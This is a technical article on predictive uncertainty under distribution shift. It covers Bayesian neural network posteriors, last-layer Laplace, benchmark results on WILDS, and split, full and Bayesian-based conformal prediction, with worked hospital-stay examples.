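Suppose the first hospital never ran a certain blood test and recorded its result as zero for every patient. A linear regression trained on these records predicts the length of a hospital stay from the usual inputs and adds w times the test result, where w is an unknown weight. The prior for w is a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 days per unit. Since w is always multiplied by zero in these records, every value of w fits them equally well, and the posterior for w is the same as the prior.

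At the second hospital, a patient arrives with a test result of 4. Without the test, the model would predict 5 days with a standard deviation of 1. The test adds 4w, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 days. The prediction is still 5 days, but its standard deviation rises to √(1 + 4), or 2.2, and the 95% interval widens from about 3–7 days to 0.6–9.4. A model that kept only the most probable value, w = 0, would still give an interval of about 3–7 days.

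*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) derives the general rule for linear regression. If the weights have independent priors with mean zero and variance α², moving a test input by a vector v perpendicular to every training input leaves the mean prediction unchanged and adds α²‖v‖² to the prediction's variance.

A Gaussian process behaves similarly without needing a new input variable. A common choice makes the function values at two inputs a distance d apart correlated by exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale that the modeller sets or estimates. If the prior standard deviation is s, then after one exact observation the variance at distance d is

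s²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)).

The standard deviation is 10% of s at a tenth of a length scale from the observation, 80% at one length scale, and nearly 100% at three. The mean prediction returns to the prior mean as the distance grows.

In both models, the uncertainty far from the data comes from the prior. The interval of 0.6–9.4 days depends on the figure of 0.5, which the modeller chose before seeing any blood test results. If each unit of the test added three days, the patient would stay for 17 days, far outside the interval. The posterior correctly reflects the lack of information about the test in the records, but the size of the resulting uncertainty is an assumption.

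### A posterior that settles on the wrong line

The argument fails in a different way when the model is misspecified. Suppose a modeller fits a straight line with normal noise to 1,000 noiseless points of y = x², evenly spaced between x = 0 and x = 1. The best-fitting line is y = x − 1/6. At x = 3, the 95% posterior predictive interval is 2.83 ± 0.15, but the true value is 9.

No line can follow the curve, so the model treats the gaps between them as noise with a standard deviation of 1/√180, or about 0.075. With n points and a flat prior, the predictive variance at x is approximately

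(1/180) · (1 + 1/n + 12(x − ½)²/n).

The 1 in the parentheses represents the assumed noise. The other two terms come from uncertainty about the line and add up to 76/n at x = 3. In the table, the noise level is fixed at its fitted value.

| Points | Uncertainty about the line at x = 3 | 95% interval at x = 3 | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 0.40 | 2.83 ± 0.43 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.04 | 2.83 ± 0.15 | 6.17 |
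| 100,000 | ± 0.004 | 2.83 ± 0.15 | 6.17 |

More data narrows the interval because fewer lines fit almost as well as the best one. But the remaining lines are all close to y = x − 1/6, the line nearest to the curve between 0 and 1, and more points from the same range only locate that line more precisely. By 1,000 points, the lines give almost the same prediction at x = 3, so averaging them adds almost no uncertainty.

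A coverage check on source data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the 95% intervals contain the true value about 96% of the time on new points between 0 and 1. A plot of the errors would show the curve, and a modeller who then added an x² term would get the correct answer of 9. But the same 1,000 points are also consistent with a function that follows x² up to x = 1 and is flat after that. The true value at x = 3 would then be 1, and the quadratic model would predict 9 with near certainty.

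### Weights that the data never constrained

Neural networks are flexible enough that misspecification is often less of a worry. But this flexibility can cause problems under shift when the training data provide no information about some weights, which leaves the posterior over those weights the same as the prior.

Researchers discovered this when they computed a network's posterior with unusual accuracy. The exact average runs over millions of weights and has no closed form, so most methods replace the posterior with something simpler. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior density and records its positions. If the simulation runs long enough, these positions are samples from the true posterior. A single sample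 can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and the team spread the work over 512 specialised processors.

The HMC average was more accurate than standard training and deep ensembles on ordinary test images, but it often did worse than a single conventionally trained network on shifted ones. Conventional training approximates the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average beat the MAP network by more than five percentage points. Under the strongest pixelation, when people could still easily recognise the images, HMC's accuracy was 44% and MAP's was 69%.

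Izmailov and colleagues traced this to a simple property of the training data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edge of the image are black in every training example and have the value zero. Consider the weight w that connects one of these pixels to a unit in the first layer. It always multiplies zero, so the likelihood of the training data D doesn't depend on it. If the prior also treats w as independent of all the other weights W′, the posterior factorises:

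p(w, W′ | D) = p(w) · p(W′ | D).

The posterior for w is therefore the same as its prior, as in the blood test example. The prior is usually a normal distribution centred on zero, so each posterior sample draws a random value of w from that distribution, while the MAP solution sets w to exactly zero.

If noise in a test image turns the edge pixel grey, the MAP network ignores the pixel, but each network sampled from the posterior multiplies its value by a random weight. These random contributions cancelled in the mean of the linear regression and only widened the interval, but they don't cancel in a neural network because its units are nonlinear. For example, if a ReLU unit receives 1 from the rest of the image, and the corrupted pixel has the value 5 and a weight w drawn from a standard normal distribution, the unit's average output is E[max(0, 1 + 5w)], about 2.5 instead of 1. Later layers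 receive this distorted signal from many units. If the corrupted pixel is bright enough, the class that a sampled network predicts generally depends on its random weights and no longer on the digit.

Permanently black pixels are easy to find and remove, but any linear dependency among the inputs has the same effect. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. Rotating the coordinates turns the difference between the pixels into an input that is always zero. Independent normal priors with equal variances keep their form under rotation, so the previous argument applies. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over the image, the dependencies that matter are those within each patch.

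Real images rarely satisfy such equations exactly, but they vary very little in some directions. The researchers added noise to MNIST digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The MAP network was very robust to this noise and the HMC average was not, but both reacted similarly to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The explanation also accounts for which corruptions do the most damage. HMC did badly on random noise, which breaks the dependencies between neighbouring pixels. A convolutional Bayesian network did well when digits were moved sideways, which leaves those dependencies intact within patches.

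Small training sets leave more directions unconstrained. With 50 MNIST training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on the ordinary test set and MAP reached 66.4%, but with 1,000 images their accuracies differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

These results are mostly about accuracy, and the calibration results were more mixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC had a lower average ECE than the MAP network, but under the strongest pixelation and impulse noise it was worse on both ECE and log loss. Deep ensembles were much better calibrated than either under strong corruption. Izmailov and colleagues also object that a good measure of uncertainty should not become very large for a slightly noisy image that is still easy to recognise.

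### A prior that ignores unfamiliar directions

The proposed remedy changes the prior for the first layer. *EmpCov*, short for empirical covariance, replaces the independent normal distributions with

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance s², the weights have prior variance αs² + ε. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, only ε remains, so posterior samples have weights close to zero there, much like the MAP solution.

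For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It hardly helped with fog or increased brightness, which shift the average pixel value, so Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior for those cases. On CIFAR-10, EmpCov improved results more widely and was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on ECE and log loss. It did not help when the researchers added pixels that revealed the label to the training images and removed them at test time. Those pixels varied a great deal in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

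EmpCov assumes that whatever didn't vary in training doesn't matter. That is sensible for camera noise, but not for the blood test. In the regression example, such a prior would hold w close to zero and bring the interval back to 3–7 days, removing the extra uncertainty that was the reason for using a posterior. In the training data, an edge pixel and a new medical test are both columns of zeros. Only outside knowledge can distinguish them, and in a Bayesian model that knowledge has to come from the prior.

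### Approximate methods that do better than HMC

The same analysis largely explains why many approximate Bayesian methods had performed well under shift even though the more accurate posterior performed badly. A deep ensemble averages several MAP solutions, each of which has weights near zero in the unconstrained directions. Dropout also starts from something close to a MAP solution. SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training, has small weights in the same directions because training has already pushed them towards zero.

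Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. In the example of two equal pixels, the exact posterior is narrow for the sum of the two weights and wide for their difference. With independent distributions, the sum and the difference have the same variance, so the method can't keep the sum narrow without also restricting the difference. This approximation error happens to protect the network when the two pixels differ in a new input. The network has no such protection for pixels that were always black in training, because independent distributions can match the prior on their weights exactly.

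The table gives the accuracy of a small fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

HMC may not have sampled the posterior properly. In the original study, Izmailov and colleagues compared separate runs and found that about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence check, but some individual weights clearly failed it. Seligmann and colleagues note that critics have questioned the samples because predictions from different runs don't agree well enough. Poor sampling could affect the exact size of the drop from 69% to 44%. It doesn't affect the argument about black pixels, which concerns the posterior itself and doesn't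 depend on sampling.

Closeness to the HMC predictions is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for shifted data. Seligmann and colleagues found that SWAG and dropout came closer to those predictions than deep ensembles did on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This is evidence that SWAG and dropout approximate the posterior better, but HMC itself had done poorly on several of the same corruptions.

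### Bayesian only in the last layer

An approach that needs less computation is to treat only the last layer of a trained network as uncertain and keep the other layers fixed. The fixed layers turn an input into a list of features, which a Bayesian linear classifier then classifies. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that this prevents the arbitrarily high confidence that ReLU networks can reach far from the training data.

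With two classes, let m be the mean of the logit under the posterior and v its variance. A standard approximation gives the averaged confidence as

sigmoid(|m| / √(1 + πv/8)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For an ordinary network, v is zero, and the confidence approaches one as m grows. In the Bayesian version, scaling the input up by a large factor t eventually multiplies m by about t and v by about t², so the fraction stops growing at roughly 1.6 · |m|/√v. The sign of the logit doesn't change, so the predicted class stays the same and only the confidence falls. This is the good behaviour of the linear regression, and the fixed earlier layers add no random signals of their own.

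The limit is below one but can still be high. Confidence levels off at 69% if the mean logit is half its standard deviation, and at 99.2% if it is three times its standard deviation. A larger prior variance lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance to give high confidence on validation images and low confidence on random noise, so the width of the posterior depended partly on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

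They implemented the method with the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights whose width depends on how sharply the posterior falls off around them. On noise images scaled up 100 times, confidence was 99–100% for ordinary two-class networks and 51–68% for the last-layer method. However, for a classifier of two handwritten digits, the method lowered average confidence on normal test images from 99.9% to 79.4%. The predicted classes, and therefore the accuracy, stayed the same, so at least one of these averages must differ from the accuracy by ten points or more.

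The proof covers two-class problems, and experiments with ten classes gave mixed results. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer method lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a CIFAR-10 classifier but only from 100% to 99.9% for an MNIST classifier. Treating all layers as uncertain, with a more detailed Laplace approximation, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%. When the CIFAR-10 network received photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, the last-layer method reduced average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 54.6%, so the Bayesian method had a smaller advantage on this less extreme input.

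### Tests on shifts from real applications

WILDS is a collection of benchmarks with real-world shifts, such as tissue images from different hospitals or wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On five of its data sets, *Laplace Redux* (2021) found that the Laplace approximation was significantly better calibrated than MAP, especially on the shifted data, and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling. This is good evidence against using the raw MAP network, but it doesn't show that the posterior was needed, because temperature scaling doesn't use one.

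Seligmann and colleagues ran a broader comparison on six WILDS data sets. They tested Bayesian methods alone and in ensembles, where each member is a posterior approximation. On the image classification tasks, all of these ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than any single approximation. They improved only slightly on an ordinary deep ensemble, in which each member is a single trained network.

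No single approximation was reliable across tasks. The Laplace approximation was very well calibrated on the wildlife photographs but did poorly on satellite images from new years and on microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches. Variational methods, with one exception, lost a lot of accuracy on the cell images. Ensembling mostly lowered a method's confidence, which improved calibration when the members were overconfident but tended to produce underconfidence when they were already well calibrated. Averaging can therefore improve calibration under shift without measuring how unfamiliar an input is, because most networks start out too confident.

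The researchers left tissue images from different hospitals, a natural test case, out of their main comparison. Much of the fall in performance on these images came from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features using statistics of the data, rather than from the images themselves. A posterior over the weights would not have revealed that cause.

### Bayesian fine-tuning

Starting from a pretrained model weakens the argument from disagreement. A posterior over only the last layer, or over a small set of added weights, treats the pretrained weights as certain, so it can represent uncertainty about the new task but not about the features the task relies on. A similar problem can affect ensembles whose members all start from the same pretrained weights.

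Seligmann and colleagues saw signs of this with DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned to detect toxic comments and to predict star ratings from product reviews. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. The researchers suspect that all members settled in the same region of the posterior because they began close together. But ensembling helped their image classifiers, which also started from shared pretrained weights, so the type of model or task must matter too.

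A mean-field posterior over DistilBERT's last layer gave the highest accuracy on both tasks, but it was no better calibrated than MAP and clearly more overconfident on the reviews. SWAG was the least confident method, which made it underconfident on the reviews. Both tasks involve choosing a label from a short list, so the results can't show how a posterior would affect the confidence of a model that writes long answers.

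Function-space methods put the prior on a network's outputs instead of its weights. A modeller can then specify directly how uncertain the predictions should be far from the data, without working out what a distribution over millions of weights implies. Seligmann and colleagues did not test these methods, but in the 2026 satellite study a Gaussian process, their simplest relative, helped under severe cloud and made results worse on clean images.

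Lehmann and colleagues first tried a kernel whose correlations fade with distance, like the one described above, but it gave unstable results for several encoders. They switched to a linear kernel, which makes the process equivalent to a Bayesian linear classifier on the embedding. Its uncertainty can grow only if the embedding changes. If a cloudy image has an embedding similar to that of a clear one, any posterior built on those embeddings will give the two images similar uncertainty.

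## Exchangeability and the conformal guarantee

A Bayesian credible set is only as reliable as its model and prior. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used conformal method, instead measures how far a model's predictions miss on labelled calibration examples and makes its prediction sets large enough to allow for misses of that size. Its coverage guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong, but the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration examples.

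### Exchangeability and independence

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ exchangeable if

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) have the same joint distribution for every permutation σ of 1, …, n.

With labelled data, each Zᵢ is a pair (Xᵢ, Yᵢ). The definition implies that all the pairs have the same distribution, but they may depend on one another.

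Suppose an urn holds three red balls and seven black ones, and someone draws two without putting the first back. The probability of red and then black is 3/10 × 7/9, and the probability of black and then red is 7/10 × 3/9. Both equal 7/30, so the order doesn't matter and the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, though, because the second ball has a 3/10 chance of being red, like the first, but this falls to 2/9 if the first ball was red.

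Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but independence alone is not enough. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, followed by a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The tosses are independent, but the probability of heads then tails is 15%, while that of tails then heads is 35%. Distribution shift often has this form. For example, the patients at a second hospital may have no connection with those at the first, but come from a different distribution.

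### Split conformal prediction

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y).
2. Compute the scores of the n examples in the calibration set.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, let q be infinite.
4. For a new input x, report every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

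Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the prediction. For 19 calibration patients, the errors in order of size are

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.1, 4.5.

With α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 3.1 days. If the model predicts a stay of 5 days for a new patient, the 90% prediction set runs from 1.9 to 8.1 days. For a classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates define a label's score as one minus the probability the model gives it. With a threshold of 0.85, the prediction set contains every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

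The n + 1 in step 3 accounts for the new patient. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, which is to add an infinitely large score to the calibration scores and take the 90% quantile of the longer list. The correction matters most when the calibration set is small. With ten scores, the ordinary 90% quantile is the ninth smallest, which would give coverage of 9/11, or 82%. With eight or fewer scores, the threshold is infinite and the 90% set contains every possible outcome.

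### Why the sets have the right coverage

The calibration scores are S₁ to S₁₉, and S₂₀ is the new patient's score, computed with the true length of stay. The prediction set contains the true length of stay if S₂₀ is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, this happens exactly when S₂₀ is among the 18 smallest of all 20 scores.

The developers trained the model on other patients, so s is a fixed function here, and applying it to exchangeable pairs gives exchangeable scores. This is the line of the proof where exchangeability enters:

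P(S₂₀ has rank r among S₁, …, S₂₀) = 1/20 for r = 1, …, 20.

Adding up the probabilities of the first 18 ranks gives a coverage of 18/20, or 90%. For other values of n and α, as long as k is at most n, the coverage is k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. This coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new patients, so the coverage with any one calibration set may be higher or lower.

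The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration patients, which raises the threshold and widens the intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score of random noise gives valid coverage. The prediction sets are then random selections of labels, just large enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the calibration examples and the new case only need to be exchangeable given the training data, so the training data can come from a different distribution. A second hospital could install the first hospital's model, calibrate it on 19 of its own patients and have a valid 90% prediction set for the next patient. The guarantee fails when the distribution shifts between calibration and use.

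### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction has to hold back data that could have improved the model. Errors on the training data are no substitute for calibration scores, because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones. Full conformal prediction gets round this by including the new case in the training data. Its outcome is unknown, so the method tries each candidate outcome y in turn. It adds (x, y) to the n labelled examples, refits the model to all n + 1 cases and computes their scores. It keeps y if

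p(y) = (1 + number of labelled examples scoring at least as high as the new case) / (n + 1)

is greater than α. This p(y) is the p-value of a test of whether the new case, with outcome y, is exchangeable with the others. The prediction set consists of all the outcomes that the test does not reject.

Suppose four patients stayed for 2, 3, 5 and 6 days, the model predicts the mean for everyone, and α = 0.2. A candidate value for a new patient then drops out of the set only if its error is larger than all four of the others. With a candidate of 7 days, the mean of the five values is 4.6. The candidate's error is 2.4 and the two-day patient's is 2.6, so 7 stays in the set. With a candidate of 8 days, the mean is 4.8 and the two errors are 3.2 and 2.8, so 8 drops out. Trying every value gives a set from 0.67 to 7.33 days. Fitting the mean to the four patients alone and using their largest error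 would give a narrower interval, from 2 to 6 days.

The earlier coverage proof applies to the refit in which y is the true outcome. In that refit, the new case has the same role in training as the other n, so all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, provided that the fit does not depend on the order of the data. The other refits affect the size of the set but not whether it contains the true outcome.

Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, so its sets are often smaller, but it has to refit the model for every candidate outcome. The 1998 method for support vector machines was a full conformal method and had only two candidate labels to try. For a large neural network, even a few refits per prediction would usually take too much computation, so most applications use the split version.

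### Coverage for a given input or group

Now suppose that the patients fall into two groups. In group A, which makes up 90% of the first hospital's patients, the model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 day. In group B, the standard deviation is 3 days. With a large calibration set, the threshold q for 90% coverage satisfies

0.9 · P(|error in A| ≤ q) + 0.1 · P(|error in B| ≤ q) = 0.9,

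which gives q ≈ 1.93 days. An interval of ±1.93 days around the prediction has the promised marginal coverage of 90%. But it contains the true length of stay for 94.6% of patients in group A and only 48.0% of those in group B.

A patient in group B would prefer a guarantee that holds for similar patients, or ideally for each input x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why a method cannot usefully guarantee input-conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. It restates a theorem by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) for numerical outcomes. If a method has this coverage for every possible distribution, its prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero on its own. When the inputs include a continuous measurement,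 such as exact body temperature, that normally means almost every input.

To see why, suppose a patient has a temperature of 38.2714 °C, which no earlier patient had exactly. The data can't rule out a distribution in which everyone within a tiny range around that temperature stays for 40 days, or for 400. If the range is small enough, the labelled data will almost certainly contain nobody from it, so the method will report the same set whether or not these unusual patients exist. To cover them in case they do, the set must include any given length of stay with a probability of about 1 − α or more. The expected length of the set is the integral of these probabilities over all possible lengths of stay, so it is infinite if stays have no upper limit.

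Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to meet it is to require marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the sets may miss only 0.5% of all outcomes. Even if all the misses fall in one group that makes up 10% of the population, that group still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no method valid for every distribution can do essentially better.

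This crude solution widens the intervals by an amount that depends on the distribution of the errors. If they are normal with the same standard deviation everywhere, a 99.5% interval extends 2.81 standard deviations either side of the prediction, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval, so it is 43% wider. The increase is larger if the errors have heavier tails or the groups are smaller. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

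Coverage is still possible within each of a short list of groups chosen in advance. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately. In the example, this gives thresholds of 1.64 days for group A and 4.93 days for group B, with 90% coverage in both. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and use the largest of those for the patient's groups. The intervals can stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

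### When the mix of patients changes

Suppose half of the second hospital's patients belong to group A and half to group B, and the errors within each group have the same distribution as before. This is a covariate shift. The interval of ±1.93 days now covers about 71% of patients, the average of 94.6% and 48.0%. The table gives the coverage of this interval for other mixes and the threshold that would have given 90%.

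| Share of group A in the target | Coverage of ±1.93 days | Threshold needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.6% | 1.64 days |
| 90% (as in the source) | 90.0% | 1.93 days |
| 50% | 71.3% | 3.85 days |
| 0% | 48.0% | 4.93 days |

The rank argument fails because a patient from the second hospital is more likely to belong to group B, so the new score is more likely to be among the highest. More calibration data from the first hospital wouldn't help, since it would only bring the threshold closer to 1.93. Separate thresholds for the two groups would have remained valid under this shift. Weighting the calibration examples can also correct the single threshold if the density ratio is known.

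A shift towards easier cases has the opposite effect. If all the target patients belong to group A, coverage rises to 94.6%, and the intervals are 17% wider than necessary. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern for mixtures of any number of subpopulations, with undercoverage when those with high scores make up a larger share and overcoverage when those with low scores do.

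Under covariate shift, the coverage of a fixed threshold q is the average of P(s(X, Y) ≤ q | X = x) over the target inputs. Coverage stays at 90% for every shift only if this probability is 90% at almost every input. A method that guaranteed this for all distributions would have input-conditional coverage, which the impossibility theorem rules out for any useful method.

### De Finetti's theorem

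Exchangeability is also the usual starting point of Bayesian models. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable exactly when there is a distribution μ on the numbers between 0 and 1 such that, for every n,

P(Y₁ = y₁, …, Yₙ = yₙ) = ∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dμ(θ),

where r is the number of yeses among y₁, …, yₙ. The sequence therefore behaves as if someone had drawn θ from μ and then generated each outcome independently with probability θ of a yes. According to the history in Angelopoulos and colleagues, Hewitt and Savage extended the theorem in 1955 to much more general kinds of data. In their version, an entire distribution P takes the place of θ.

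In Bayesian terms, μ is the prior. If μ is uniform, the probability of another yes is (r + 1)/(n + 2), as in Dawid's example. The outcomes are exchangeable but not independent, because each one carries information about θ. A modeller who believes the order of an infinite sequence is irrelevant is therefore committed to a model with some prior, although the theorem doesn't determine which prior.

De Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences. If an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, two draws without replacement always give different colours. If the draws were instead independent given a probability θ of red, they would match with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², which is at least 1/2 for every θ and so also when averaged over any prior. No prior can reproduce the urn's draws, although they are exchangeable. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1980 that the theorem holds approximately if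 the sequence is part of a much longer exchangeable one. The conformal proof doesn't use de Finetti's theorem and needs only the n + 1 cases to be exchangeable, so it also applies to the urn.

Both traditions therefore usually treat the new case as exchangeable with the old ones. Conformal prediction uses only the fact that every rank is then equally likely, so its guarantee holds for every μ. A Bayesian modeller also chooses a prior and a family of distributions. The resulting model gives a full probability distribution for the next outcome, but its probabilities are only as good as those choices.

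### Which shifts a regression model can tolerate

A Bayesian regression model can do with less than full exchangeability. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, write its posterior predictive distribution as

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ f(y | x, θ) · ∏ᵢ f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) · π(θ) dθ,

where f is the model for the outcome given the input and π is the prior. Reordering the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) leaves the product unchanged, so the model treats them symmetrically. But the formula has no term for the distribution of the inputs. A new input can therefore come from a different distribution without making the formula wrong, as long as f and θ stay the same. In other words, the model can tolerate covariate shift.

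If θ comes from the prior, the outcomes follow f, and the inputs carry no information about θ, then a 90% credible set contains the outcome with probability at least 90% at every input, including inputs far from the training data. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns methods that must work for every distribution, and the Bayesian model excludes most distributions.

In the two-group example, a Bayesian model with a separate noise level for each group will, given enough data, produce intervals of ±1.64 days for group A and ±4.93 days for group B. Its coverage is 90% at both hospitals. A model with one noise level for all patients will produce an estimated standard deviation of √(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9), or 1.34 days, and intervals of ±2.21 days for everyone. Its coverage is 93% at the first hospital and 76% at the second. Under this shift, the misspecified model does only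 slightly better than the single conformal threshold.

A conformal method can get the same protection by using a different score. The scaled residual score, |y − f(x)|/σ(x), divides the error of a prediction f(x) by an estimate σ(x) of the noise at that input. If σ is 1 in group A and 3 in group B, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and a threshold of 1.64 gives the same intervals as the correct Bayesian model. Coverage at the second hospital then depends on σ(x) being right, as it does for the Bayesian model. If σ(x) is wrong, the conformal intervals still have 90% marginal coverage at the first hospital, but the Bayesian intervals may not.

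Concept shift and label shift both change the distribution of the outcome given the input, so neither method is protected against them. Suppose the second hospital discharges patients later, so those in group A stay two days longer than similar patients at the first. Both methods' intervals for group A are then centred two days too low, and coverage in that group falls to 36% for the Bayesian interval of ±1.64 days and 47% for the conformal interval of ±1.93 days.

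## Conformal prediction sets built from a Bayesian posterior

The scaled residual score takes only a prediction and a noise level from the model. A Bayesian model provides a full probability distribution for the outcome, and the most common way of combining the two traditions uses all of it. The nonconformity score is the posterior predictive density with a minus sign,

s(x, y) = −p(y | x, D),

so outcomes that the model considers less likely get higher scores. The prediction set contains every outcome whose density is above a cutoff, and the conformal step sets the cutoff.

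The smallest 90% credible set, known as the highest posterior density (HPD) set, also contains every outcome whose density is above a cutoff. Its cutoff is chosen so that the set holds 90% of the model's probability, which gives 90% coverage only if the model is right. The conformal cutoff depends instead on the densities the model gave to observed outcomes. If the new case is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the rank argument guarantees marginal coverage for any model and any prior. The posterior still determines where the set lies, how wide it is at each input and whether it has gaps.

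The four patients who stayed in hospital for 2, 3, 5 and 6 days show this division of labour. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and the prior for the mean counts as much as one extra patient. The posterior predictive density then falls off symmetrically around a weighted average of the data and the prior mean. Bersson and Hoff derived an exact formula for the full conformal set in this model, which Deliu and Liseo reproduce. It gives these 80% sets:

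| Prior for the mean stay | 80% prediction set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.67 to 7.33 days | 6.67 |
| 3 days, counting as one patient | 0.5 to 6.5 days | 6.0 |
| 20 days, counting as one patient | 2 to 15 days | 13.0 |

The coverage is 80% in all three rows. A sensible prior makes the set narrower, and a bad one nearly doubles its width.

The idea of building conformal prediction sets from a Bayesian posterior is about as old as conformal prediction. Earlier writers called it "de-Bayesing", "frequentizing" or "conformalizing" a Bayesian model, but they worked only with conjugate models, whose posteriors have exact formulas.

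### Reweighting instead of refitting

Most Bayesian models have no such formula. Modellers fit them by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes HMC, and one fit can take minutes or hours. Full conformal prediction would need a new fit for every candidate outcome of every new case. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, showed how to do it with a single fit:

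1. Fit the model to the n labelled examples once and keep T draws θ₁, …, θ_T from the posterior.
2. For a candidate outcome y at the new input x, give each draw the weight w_t = f(y | x, θ_t) / Σₛ f(y | x, θₛ), where f is the model's density for an outcome given the input and the parameters.
3. Approximate the predictive density of each of the n + 1 cases by Σ_t w_t f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ_t).
4. Keep y if more than a share α of the n + 1 densities, counting the candidate's own, are no higher than the candidate's.

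The second step works because, by Bayes' rule, adding a case to the data multiplies the posterior by the likelihood of that case. The old draws therefore represent the new posterior once each is weighted in proportion to this likelihood. Fong and Holmes call the method add-one-in importance sampling.

For the same four patients, a flat prior on the mean stay θ and a known standard deviation of 2 days give a normal posterior for θ with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. In this example, the sampler returns only three draws, and the candidate is a stay of 8 days.

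| Draw of θ | Weight before | Density of 8 days | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.009 | 9% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.027 | 27% |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0.065 | 64% |

With the new weights, the four patients have predictive densities of 0.090, 0.143, 0.186 and 0.152, and the candidate of 8 days has 0.050. The candidate ranks lowest of the five, so its p-value is 1/5 and it is excluded from the set at α = 0.2. A candidate of 6.5 days has a higher density than the two-day patient, so its p-value is 2/5 and it is included. Three draws are far too few for real use, but with thousands the set approaches the exact one, which runs from 0.67 to 7.33 days.

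For each new input, the method evaluates the likelihood T × (n + g) times and then does about g × T × n multiplications, where T is the number of posterior draws, n is the number of labelled examples and g is the number of candidates on a grid. With 8,000 draws, 309 labelled examples and 100 candidates, that is roughly 250 million multiplications, which take milliseconds on a graphics processor.

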